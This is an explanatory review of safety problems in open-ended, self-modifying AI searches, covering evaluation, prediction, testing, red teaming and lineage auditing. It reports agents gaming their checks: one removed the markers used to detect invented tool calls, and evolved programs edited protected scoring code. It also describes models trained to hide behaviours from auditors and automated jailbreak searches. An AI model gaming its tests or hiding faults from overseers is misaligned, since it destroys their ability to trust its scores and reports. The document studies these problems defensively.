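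After 150 rounds, the best agent that had not gamed the check scored 1.67. Its lineage had first improved the records of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still invented tool calls. It got that score by removing the markers that the check used to detect them.

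The search rewarded an absence of markers in the text, although the goal was to eliminate invented tool calls. The case reveals less about the agent's incentives. A language model rewrote some record-keeping code and the result happened to score well, so the agent may not have been trying to cheat. That possibility is not very reassuring for safety, because selection would favour the change either way.

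Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they generated. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could move agents further from what their developers want with each generation.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, measured how common gaming was in one search. Their agents evolved programs that fit 26 circles into a square and try to maximize the sum of the radii. The best human result is 2.634. With no check for gaming, the top recorded scores of the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, exceeded ten billion. When a separate model reviewed each program for gaming, it flagged 7.8% in one setting and 16.6% in another where agents could also look up earlier attempts. It flagged none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

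Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models game the score more. They may be right, but they tested only two models on one task, with two runs per setting, which is too little to establish a trend. The reviewer was also the weaker of the two models, so it may have missed some gaming or flagged honest programs. They also write that the review improved the search, but that isn't clear. The stronger model's best valid score was the same with the review as without it in one setting, and slightly lower in the other. The experimenters could discard the impossible scores afterwards, but a gamed score of 2.64 would have been much harder to spot.

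### How selection multiplies gaming

Even rare gaming of the test can have a large effect, because a search copies only the variants that pass. If 2% of 10,000 variants exploit a flaw in the test and always pass, and 5% of the other 9,800 pass legitimately, the search selects 200 variants that exploit the flaw and 490 that don't. The variants that exploit the flaw then make up 29% of those selected, up from 2% of the population.

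In general, if $g$ is the share of gamers and $p$ is the honest pass rate, the share of gamers among those selected is

$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)p}.$$

A harder test lowers $p$ and makes the problem worse. If only 1% of the honest variants passed, gamers would make up 67% of those selected. More gaming has a similar effect. With an honest pass rate of 5% and a gaming rate of 7.8%, the lower rate that Ishibashi and colleagues measured, the share would be 63% if every gamer passed.

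A second test can remove most of the gamers. Suppose that 90% of the honest variants that passed the first test also pass the second, which leaves 441 of them. The result then depends on how many of the 200 gamers pass it too:

| Second test | Gamers who pass it | Gamers among those selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29% |
| Independent of the first flaw | 5% (10 variants) | 2% |
| Partly shares the flaw | 50% (100 variants) | 18% |
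| Fully shares the flaw | 100% (200 variants) | 31% |

Adding an independent second test brings the share of gamers back to about where it started. A second test with the same flaw as the first raises that share slightly, because it removes some honest variants and no gamers. Two tests that read the same records, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's check did, may therefore give little more protection than one. Even when the second test works, the search loses 49 honest variants.

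The effect builds up over generations if children inherit the trick. Suppose all the gamers' children pass the first test and half of the honest variants' children do. Gamers would then make up 45% of the variants selected in the next round with one test, but only about 0.3% with the independent second test in both rounds. These numbers are invented, and in a real search nobody knows the rates in advance. The calculation mainly shows that gaming can be rare before selection and still common among the variants that survive it.

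### Fixed benchmarks and hidden tests

A fixed benchmark is easy to run and repeatable, and it lets designers compare variants from different generations. But its flaws also stay fixed, so the search has the whole run to find them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" that arose when AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, was run on 67 mathematical problems. For instance, some problems required a quantity to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only a finite number of points, and the search could exploit the gaps between them.

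The flaw is often something that seemed too obvious to check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. Two evolved programs kept everything, because the scoring code never checked the limit. The search software also did not protect code that was meant to be off limits, and another program raised its score by changing it.

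Designers can close some of these gaps by preventing the search from changing important settings. In *Progress over Points* (2025), programs compete to train a small language model quickly, and the environment resets the training and test data just before each run, undoing any changes the program made to them. Some programs still gamed the score by changing the scientific logic of the task. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends restricting edits, after its researchers found that a model gamed the score more often and more subtly when it could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited changes. That advice is harder to follow in an open-ended search, whose purpose depends on freedom to change things.

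Another answer is to let the benchmark change. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score, but stay fixed within each stage so that all agents in a stage face the same standard. This lets the search improve at tasks such as writing papers, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. On two coding benchmarks, where right answers exist, the agents also beat those of an earlier system. The drawback for safety is that the search now produces the explicit incentives, so designers have to check the evaluators as well as the agents. Scores from different stages are also harder to compare.

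Hidden tests make deliberate gaming harder. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking code, though they give no figures. But the agent with the perfect score defeated the check without seeing that code. Ofria's programs couldn't read anything about their test either, and selection still favored programs that exploited its weakness. Each time the search uses a hidden test to choose parents, the next generation inherits a little information about the test. Designers who want an independent measure therefore need a test whose results never influence which variants the search copies. They also can't adjust the search after every bad result on that test, because they would then be selecting on it by hand.

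### Human preference and safety scores

People can notice problems that nobody thought to score. Anyone watching Sims's creatures could see that they weren't walking. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could choose which agents to breed, change the incentives during the search or stop an agent that is about to cause harm. They take some encouragement from fox breeders, who produced tame foxes within 30 generations by selecting for tameness. In an earlier experiment, human choices made a novelty search more efficient, but it is an open question whether they can make one safer.

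The main objection to human judgement is the time it takes. A run by Ishibashi and colleagues produced 742 programs on average, and reviewing them for ten minutes each would take a person about 124 hours. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose training a model to predict human preferences and letting it guide the search. This saves time, but the search can exploit the model's errors. When Georgiev and colleagues used cheap language models as part of the scoring, AlphaEvolve exploited their unreliability. People can also judge only what they can see and understand, and they could easily miss a rewritten logging function in a large codebase. Human judgement is probably most useful on a small sample that includes the highest scorers, especially any whose scores have jumped suddenly.

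The remaining choice is to make safety part of fitness. If safety doesn't affect which variants the search copies, selection doesn't favour keeping it, and agents may lose safeguards as they modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a search could develop better internal safeguards or more transparent agents if its evaluation rewarded them. They haven't tested this broader idea, but their experiment on invented tool use is a small version of it. That experiment produced a partial remedy, but an agent that still invented tool use also received a perfect score.

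*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a related method for training models to do machine-learning work. Some models had been submitting a shuffled copy of the sample answer, so the researchers had another model, o3-mini, inspect each program before it ran and gave a reward of −0.5 if it found gaming. This directly penalises a known kind of misbehaviour, but it still rewards programs that game the task in ways o3-mini fails to detect, so training also selects for programs that evade inspection.

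For serious harms, a minimum safety score is a better rule than a weighted average of safety and capability, because no gain in capability can make up for failing it. Suppose fitness is 80% capability and 20% safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A variant with 0.9 for capability and 0.2 for safety gets 0.76, while one with 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.66, so the search would select the unsafe one. A minimum safety score of 0.5 would exclude that variant however capable it was. In an open-ended search, though, a minimum can also exclude variants that might have been stepping stones to better and safer ones. And variants can game a minimum as easily as any other score, so designers still need a separate safety test that plays no part in selection.

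## Predicting and testing what the search will produce

A safety test can examine only variants that already exist. The people running a search can rely on the test's result for later variants only if they can predict what the search will produce. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, which would make it unsafe to rely on the result in this way.

### From novelty to unpredictability

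Their argument starts from the novelty condition, under which an observer who stops watching will always face later products that are harder to predict. They also assume that an observer who predicts a product badly had given it a low probability. It follows that the search will keep producing things the observer thought less and less likely. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries. Some would be benign, but others might help someone build a dangerous biological agent, and nobody could tell at the start which discoveries would come later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the fixed reward gives people some basis for prediction, because they can expect behaviour that earns a high reward.

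Because the formulas use averages, an observer's average error can rise even when the average probability given to what actually occurs also rises. Suppose an early product has two equally likely forms, and the observer gives each a probability of 0.45. A later product also has two equally likely forms, but the observer gives one 0.9 and the other 0.05. On the usual logarithmic measure, the average error rises from 0.80 to 1.55, while the average probability rises from 0.45 to 0.475. The extra error comes entirely from the form that the observer thought very unlikely. The higher average probability is therefore little reassurance about safety, since rare surprises may matter most.

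A more useful reply is that overseers can keep watching, and under the learnability condition their predictions improve as they see more. The argument therefore counts against relying indefinitely on one forecast. It doesn't show how well an attentive overseer could predict the next few variants. Learnability doesn't settle that either, because it requires predictions to improve but not to reach any particular accuracy.

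### From unpredictability to harm

Unpredictable products aren't necessarily dangerous. People can sometimes know the limits of what any product of a search could do without knowing what the search will produce. For example, a search that composes melodies could keep surprising its listeners indefinitely, but they would still know that the next melody won't delete their files.

To conclude that a search will become unsafe, we must also assume that it can reach harmful products and that its chance of reaching them doesn't fall quickly as it continues. Suppose each new kind of product has an independent 0.1% chance of being seriously harmful. After 1,000 kinds, the chance of at least one harmful product is 63%. If the chance instead starts at 0.1% and halves with each new kind, the total chance stays below 0.2% however long the search runs, even though both searches could be equally novel.

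The same gap explains the concession Sheth and colleagues make about alignment. Their alignment formula requires a separate measure of how far a product departs from human values, just as their risk formula requires a separate measure of harm, and the definition of open-endedness constrains neither measure.

The further premise is doubtful when the search produces a program that packs circles into a square and has no access to anything else. It is much more plausible when the search produces coding agents that can run commands on a networked computer, because they could also use the skills that raise their scores to do damage.

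### Safety certificates that expire

In Sheth and colleagues' formula for a failed safety certificate, the same observer, at time $s$, judges both the safe product at time $u$ and the risky one at time $v$. This is odd because the observer already expects the risk at $v$ and could issue a certificate that expires before then.

In a worse case, the early observer sees no trouble coming:

$$R_s(v)\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_u(v)>\epsilon, \qquad s<u<v.$$

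As before, $R$ is the expected harm and $\epsilon$ the highest acceptable level. The early observer expects the product at time $v$ to be safe, but someone who has watched until $u$ knows that it won't be. The early observer had no reason to set an expiry date before $v$, so only a new assessment before then would reveal the problem.

A certificate for an open-ended search should therefore state which variants it covers, such as those within ten generations of a tested parent that have the same tools as that parent. It should lapse early if new evidence raises the estimated risk. The ten-generation limit is arbitrary, and a better one would come from measuring how quickly the search departs from what people expect.

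### Forking a search

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. Experimenters run a search for a fixed time, then make several copies and continue each with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. They then measure how far the copies diverge. The more alike the copies end up, the more the result was determined by their shared history rather than by chance events after the split.

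Whether a search is predictable depends on what the experimenters measure. A hundred copies might contain completely different code and yet all ask before deleting a user's files, which is the behavior that matters to the user.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested varying the selection pressures and other settings, in many combinations, to find changes that reliably steer the outcome. In a more ambitious version, experimenters would train a controller that receives an exact statement of the designer's ideal objective and chooses the incentives for the search. This would show how far anyone can steer the search once they have written down the ideal objective, but not how to write it down.

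### What replays of evolution have shown

The idea comes from biology. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution would produce anything like humans again if someone could replay "life's tape", and he thought it wouldn't. He also thought the experiment was impossible, but biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with microbes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that populations that start out identical and live in the same conditions usually improve in similar ways. They differ more in the traits behind the improvement, and more still in their genes.

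The best-known case is an experiment that began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one cell. After more than 65,000 generations, all 12 grew faster and had larger cells than their ancestor. But only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, although citrate was available to all of them and feeding on it was highly beneficial. Blount and colleagues restarted this population from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its history. Across thousands of replays, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Some mutation had made the ability possible more than 10,000 generations before it appeared.

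A test of the bacteria's growth at generation 20,000 would not have revealed this. Populations that did equally well in the conditions where they evolved also often performed differently in other conditions. AI variants with equal scores on the benchmark that guided a search may likewise differ in ways that appear only in use.

Repetition was more common among close relatives than among populations with longer separate histories. Biologists still can't say in general when evolution will repeat itself. Orgogozo (2015) points out in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* that individual mutations can be unpredictable while some regularity emerges at higher levels over long periods. An AI search could similarly produce unpredictable code whose behaviour is fairly predictable.

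### Replays of program searches

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, ran almost exactly the experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues had in mind, though without a language model. They used random changes and selection to evolve small programs that had to label a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 runs produced a perfect program. For each of these three runs, they went back to every generation before the solution appeared and ran 100 copies from that point, about 37,000 extra runs in all.

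In one run, the best program had been stuck at 75% of the training cases since generation 28. Between generations 38 and 39, the share of copies that went on to find a perfect solution jumped from 1% to 40%, while the best score didn't move. The solution appeared 36 generations later. Anyone watching only the best score would have missed this jump. If a dangerous ability can develop the same way, waiting for its first visible sign may mean acting late.

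The method has two serious limits for safety work. First, replays work backwards from an outcome that someone has already seen. Second, if none of the copies shows a particular failure, its measured chance is zero at every point in the history, so experimenters can't tell whether it is getting closer. They would have to study a milder failure, such as tampering with a score, in a low-stakes system and hope that the findings also apply to more serious failures.

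The other limit is cost. A full SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. If costs are spread evenly over the run, forking 100 copies at the halfway point and running them to the end would cost about $1.1 million. Experimenters can save money by forking at a few widely spaced points and adding more only where the outcome changes sharply, but they may miss a brief rise and fall between those points.

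Studies of searches that use language models have been less complete. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) replayed 36 single steps in which a search had found a new best program, giving a language model the same prompt ten times for each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. *ReVEL* (2026) reports ten full, independent searches for rules that pack items into bins as they arrive. Their final scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.16 percentage points.

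Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, compared behaviour as well as scores. They used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, a new program had to beat the winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the winners' results against human-written opponents became more alike, while their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

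As in bacteria, performance repeats more reliably than the design behind it. We should expect this of any rewarded trait, because selection pushes every run toward whatever it rewards. Harmful side effects that nobody scores are under no such pressure and may vary much more. For example, Pelleriti and colleagues found that two different search systems both improved their public scores on one programming problem, but on hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610. None of these experiments measured whether copies of a search diverge in harmful behaviour, which is what a safety team most needs to know.

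The evidence that designers can steer a search is more encouraging. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models change a small program 300 times in a row, with no selection. When the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", a run visited 269 different programs on average. When it asked for "a small mutation", a run visited 52 on average, and nearly all of these shared one or two basic structures. Results were consistent across thirty repeats of each prompt. But prompts that seemed to mean the same thing could have very different effects, so designers need to measure the effect of a change before relying on it. Kumar and colleagues changed the selection rule instead. Making new programs face up to ten past winners, rather than only the latest, cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. Neither study tested changes meant to improve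 safety, but experimenters could use the same approach to look for some.

### What a clean test record shows

Even with good predictions, people have to test the variants they intend to use. Müller and colleagues argue that as evolving AI systems grow more complex, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic": people will judge a variant by its behaviour without understanding its inner workings. They say this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures.

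Suppose a variant fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Tests with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
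|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the variant could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. A 0.1% failure rate would be excellent for a coding agent that sometimes writes a clumsy function, but unacceptable for an agent that could wipe a company's records.

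A search makes matters worse because it produces many candidates. If 1,000 variants each fail 0.1% of the time, about 50 of them would pass 3,000 tests by chance. Developers who release only variants with clean records will pick from these 50, which are no safer than the other 950. The 95% figure holds for a variant chosen before testing, so developers should test their final choice again on fresh cases.

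The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. That assumption failed badly for Charles Ofria's self-copying programs, which evolved to behave differently under test. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks to arise when agents move from a simulation to the real world. They suggest an easy check, which is to develop the agents in one simulation and test them in another that is more accurate or has some different physical constants. An agent that fails after a small change probably isn't ready for the real world, though passing doesn't show that it is.

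Relying on behaviour may not be inevitable. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from code alone how many human-written opponents a program would beat or draw with, and it explained 46% of the variation. That is far too inaccurate to certify anything, but it could help people decide which variants to test hardest. Ecoffet and colleagues are less hopeful about neural networks, because the tools for understanding them often need manual work and suit particular designs. Those tools might not keep up with a search that invents new designs.

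### Why tests on related variants overlap

Related variants inherit the same code and often the same flaws, so a team that spreads its 3,000 tests over many of them does not get 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. If a hundred variants share a faulty instruction that matters only at the end of a financial year, testing each of them at other times of year will miss it.

Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this problem. If a team runs $n$ tests in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the tests are worth about

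$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 3,000 tests on 30 families of 100 variants each. With a correlation of only 0.2, they are worth about 144 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2%. If the members of each family always pass or fail together, the tests are worth just 30, and the bound is 9.5%. Even these figures describe the average failure rate across the variants. One variant could fail half the time and still pass its only test.

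If no failures have been recorded, the team can't estimate how correlated the variants' failures would be and has to judge this from what the variants share. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, all variants share a frozen language model, so a flaw in that model could affect every family of variants at once.

Language models may also produce less variety than the number of variants suggests. Gurkan and colleagues varied the prompt and the starting program, and in 87% of these runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure the run had already visited. Their programs were short and written in a very simple language, and selection might produce more variety, so a real search may revisit structures less often. Pelleriti and colleagues studied real searches and found that about 30% of the lines added to a program were identical to lines its lineage had deleted earlier. A fault that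 one variant removed could therefore return in its descendants, which is a good reason to repeat old tests as well as write new ones.

### Using open-ended search to find failures

If one input in a million makes an agent fail, a team would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of finding a failure. Red teaming can be much quicker because testers can learn from near misses. Open-ended search can automate red teaming. For example, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) searches for varied prompts that make a language model respond unsafely.

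Searches of this kind often use MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that divides the possible results into a grid. For attacks on a chatbot, the rows might be types of harm and the columns styles of persuasion. The algorithm takes an attack from the grid, changes it and tests the new version. It keeps the new attack if the matching cell is empty or holds a weaker one. The filled grid shows the tester many different weaknesses, whereas a search for the single strongest attack might return the same trick repeatedly.

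Kumar and colleagues' use of MAP-Elites in Core War shows how much a search can add to a language model's first attempt. A single program from the model beat 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents on average. With the best of eight attempts against each opponent, the model's programs together beat 22.1%. After 1,000 rounds of search against each opponent, the evolved programs together beat 89.1%. The search did worse in a further experiment without the grid, where all programs competed for one place.

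Core War is a game, and beating an opponent is easier to score than a subtle safety failure. Each evolved program also adapted to the one opponent it trained against, so on average it beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human-written opponents. This weakness probably matters outside the game, because attacks that worked on last month's variant may fail on this month's, even if the new variant is no safer. Red teams therefore need to run the search again as the variants change. Programs that evolved against a growing set of past winners did better against unfamiliar opponents, which suggests developing attacks against many variants at once.

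Red teaming also can't replace random testing. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. If an attack search finds nothing, the variant may be safe or the search may be poor. Teams can test the search by planting a known flaw and seeing whether the search finds it.

Sheth and colleagues want red teams to attack the whole open-ended process, for instance by building environments that encourage it to produce unsafe results. Experimenters could combine red teaming with forking by copying a search into an isolated computer and adding an easily exploited flaw to the scoring code. They could then count how many copies exploit the flaw and how many of their descendants still try to after it is removed. This would test the search's tendency to produce unsafe variants, including ones that don't exist yet.

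Such a test deliberately creates the variants that people fear, so it suits only failures that the isolated computer can contain. For worse failures, Ecoffet and colleagues pose the harder problem of "selective discovery", which means finding good results without ever running a catastrophic one. They suggest a benchmark in which a search must fill some cells of a MAP-Elites grid with good solutions but never find a high-scoring solution for forbidden cells.

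## Keeping records that make a lineage auditable

A safety test may find that a coding agent deletes files without asking, but the test doesn't show which ancestor first did this or which of the agent's relatives do it too. Developers need a record of the agent's lineage, made while the search was running, to look for the change responsible, check every variant that inherited it and go back to an ancestor without the fault.

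### What an auditor needs to know

Developers often log every call that an agent makes to a model or a tool. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that this is not enough, because an auditor mainly wants to know about the things an agent produced and how they are related. They propose giving each product a permanent identifier and linking it to its parents, its test results and the decisions people or programs made about it. For a search over agents, the record would have to answer these questions:

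| Question about a variant | What to record |
|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | All its parents |
| What changed? | The exact change, and a copy of the full variant |
| Who or what proposed the change? | The person, or the model or agent and its version |
| How did it perform? | Every test result, with the version of the test |
| Why did the search keep or reject it? | The decision and the selection rule in force |

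Rejected variants need records too. If only the successes are recorded, an auditor can't tell whether the search tried an unsafe change once or a thousand times. Yin and colleagues also want the log to be append-only, so people can add entries but never alter old ones. If a variant passes a test and a better test later exposes a fault, both results stay in the log.

They would also link each of an agent's own claims to its evidence. In their example, an agent reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points that the experiment log doesn't support. Such errors could do lasting damage in a system like Hyperagents, where agents leave notes for later generations about what worked.

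### Why the history is hard to reconstruct

Sheth and colleagues point out that open-ended systems are hard to reproduce, because small early differences can grow and nobody can easily recreate the feedback a system received. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses language models through their providers' online services. If a provider withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the run exactly, so developers need to save the models' outputs as well as the settings.

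Even a complete record shows only the order of events, so an auditor still has to work out what caused a fault. Removing a suspected change to see whether the fault disappears may not isolate the cause, because later changes may depend on the one removed. Restarting the search from before the change isn't conclusive either, because the new run may take a different path. Some faults also need two changes that could each look harmless alone, such as one that lets an agent save the passwords it comes across and another that lets it publish its logs.

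A change may matter only generations later. In the SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, agent 24 gained a tool that replaces one piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Zhang and colleagues report that many later agents built on agent 24. Any fault in the tool could therefore have spread widely. Auditors could pool safety failures across an agent's descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does with scores, and re-examine any agent that passes its tests but has many descendants that fail.

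Merging makes lineages much larger. In the Darwin Gödel Machine each child has one parent, so an agent has ten ancestors going back ten generations. If every variant combined two parents, an agent could have 2,046 ancestors over the same span. Merging two models can also mean averaging their weights, so that no part of the child comes from only one parent.

Some components come from outside the archive. All the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents depend on language models whose training history the archive doesn't contain, and personal agents such as OpenClaw download skills that strangers wrote. The developer of the search can record the exact version of such a component but must rely on others for its earlier history.

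### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's records revealed

Zhang and colleagues list the archive among their safeguards because it provides a "traceable lineage" of changes for people to review. They monitored scores and code changes during the runs and kept records that let them return to an earlier agent. They also promised to publish the full logs, including every code change, prompt and configuration.

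These records were useful in the experiment on invented tool calls, where agent 114 earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. The code change revealed a problem that couldn't be seen in the score. But a reader who didn't know how the check worked could easily have mistaken the change for routine tidying, because the agent had replaced the markers with a neat record of each tool call and described this in a comment as using a "structured format instead of text markers". Auditors therefore need the test's code as well as the agent's.

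The records also need to include the change itself, not only its stated purpose. A log that recorded only aims would not distinguish two agents described in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), an analysis of published results. Both set out to edit files more precisely, but one solved 23.3% of its tasks and the other 40.5%.

The archive also leaves out child agents that could no longer edit code, which were nearly half of the children in the SWE-bench run. An auditor would have to check the run's logs for anything unsafe that those agents did before the search discarded them.

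Hyperagents need a fuller record because the procedure that proposes changes can itself be modified. An auditor who finds a bad change needs to know which version of the procedure proposed it, since that version may have proposed other bad changes.

### Changes in weights and memory

The Darwin Gödel Machine is easy to audit because all its changes are in readable code. If a search changes a model's weights instead, comparing two versions gives only a long list of numbers.

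*AuditBench* shows how hard the effects of such a change can be to detect. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They used adapters to put the behaviours into the weights and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigator agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the inside of the network did less well.

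A record of the training data would have helped far more. Some of the models learned their behaviour from documents that openly described it, and the others from conversations that demonstrated it, so someone who read a small sample of the data could probably have identified the behaviour. Data from a real search might be less revealing, but developers should still save it with the weights.

An agent's memory is easier to read than its weights, but the sources of what it remembers are easily lost. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, says that agents storing memories as plain text can attribute facts to the wrong source or give them an authority they never had. An instruction from a web page might then look like one from the user. Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), found that existing systems often record sources or tool calls but seldom connect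 them to the history of an agent's memory. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the whole chain of records.

### Lineage records for the whole system

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for seven kinds of component. They build on the view of Müller and colleagues that adapters, further-trained models and merged models are the genetic material of evolving AI. Their letter names the components but doesn't specify what each record should contain. A workable minimum might be:

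| Component | What to keep |
|---|---|
| System prompts | Every version, and who or what edited it |
| Memory states | Regular copies, with the source and date of each entry |
| Tool libraries | The version, publisher and permissions of each tool |
| Adapters | The weights, training data and base model |
| Model merges | All the parent models and the merging method |
| Reward models | Each version, its training data and the variants it scored |
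| Deployment configurations | The model version, access rights and limits at each date |

An auditable record of a lineage covers several things that an archive of code would miss. One is a change to the reward model, which scores behaviour during training. A small change can affect every variant trained afterwards, even if the agents' code stays the same.

The main drawback of a permanent log is privacy, since a personal agent's memory may contain emails that its user later wants to delete. Developers could store the contents separately and log only a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the contents. After a deletion, the log would still show that an entry had existed and when it changed.

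Rana and Singh also want independent logging of high-risk tool calls. Agent 114 illustrates why, since the markers it removed came from its own code. Software that the agents can't edit should write the log. Otherwise, a variant could escape notice by changing its own record.

A central log is practical when one program creates all the variants, but less so when many computers create them. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024) reports that communication overhead and the risk of lost data make central tracking hard to scale. Researchers in artificial life usually delete the records of extinct lineages to save memory, which could destroy evidence that safety auditors would need about unsafe variants that died out.

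*A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (2024) explains hereditary stratigraphy, an alternative that needs no central log. Each child inherits its parent's list of random numbers and adds a new one. If two variants' lists match for 40 entries and differ at the next, their lineages split at that point. The lists show how variants are related but not what changed. An agent that can rewrite its own code might also delete its list or copy another agent's.

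### Understanding designs that nobody planned

Records of a design are of limited use if nobody can understand it. An AI-generating algorithm might produce a new kind of network with its own way of learning, much as evolution produced brains. Ecoffet and colleagues note that neuroscientists have not managed to reverse-engineer the human brain in the whole history of their field. They fear that even a moderately complex new architecture could take enormous human effort to understand, so they call for interpretability methods that work automatically on unfamiliar designs. For now, they suggest trying existing methods on agents from today's open-ended searches.

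*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that most existing methods for studying a model's internals were developed for transformers, the design behind most language models. In activation patching, for example, a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and sees how the final answer changes. The result is harder to interpret in a "mixture of experts", a variant of the transformer that sends each input through only a few of its many sub-networks. The copied output can change which sub-networks run later, so the researcher can't easily separate its direct effect from the effect of the new route. This problem arises even though people designed the variant and know exactly how it works, and a search could produce much stranger ones.

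Some evidence suggests that methods can transfer between designs. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) found close matches in Pythia, a transformer, for nearly all the internal features of Mamba, a language model with a different design. It concludes that existing methods would probably work on models like Mamba. But some matches may have occurred by chance, because the researchers searched a larger set of Pythia features. Both models were also designed by people, so the result gives only weak grounds for optimism about evolved designs.

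### What automated interpretability agents can do

Language-model agents can now do some of the work by hypothesising what part of a network does and running experiments to check. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 84 small networks whose workings were already known. The agents received a list of the components that mattered and had to explain them. The highest scores were 79% for putting the 163 components in the right category and 83% for correctly describing the networks' tasks. Detailed descriptions of the components were weaker, with a top average of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with a sensible hypothesis but often failed to test it properly.

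*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with those of human experts on six published problems. The agent looked competitive, but it may have remembered some of the published answers, and the experts weren't always reliable. The experts had described one component as attending to the previous word, or part of a word, but that was where it attended most strongly in only 42% of 150 new examples. Letting the agent design its own experiments gave no consistent advantage over showing it a fixed set of results. However, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) found that repeated experiments improved explanations of single features. Its agents also leave a record of the hypotheses they tested, which a person can check.

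These agents can help an auditor, but they can't yet certify that a network is safe. Even the investigator in *AuditBench* was looking for behaviours that people had planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help with planted behaviours may not help with ones that arise naturally. All these experiments used transformers. More capable agents would probably do better on the same tests, but that wouldn't show how well they can explain a design that a search produced.

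An auditor should state how much of a network the analysis covered. If a search of particular components finds no mechanism for deception, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that result instead of claiming that no such mechanism exists.

### Auditing 80 changes or a million

People could read all 80 changes in a run the size of the Darwin Gödel Machine's in 40 hours, at half an hour each. But FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to evolve programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins, according to Sheth and colleagues. If each iteration produced one change, reading them all at the same pace would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years. Even at one minute each, it would take more than nine working years.

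Suppose auditors read a random share $f$ of the changes and $k$ of all the changes are harmful. If they recognise every harmful change they read, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

A 1% sample has a 1% chance of catching a single harmful change. If there are a hundred harmful changes, the chance of catching at least one is 63%, though on average the sample contains only one of them. Finding one would alert the auditors, but they would still have to look for the other 99.

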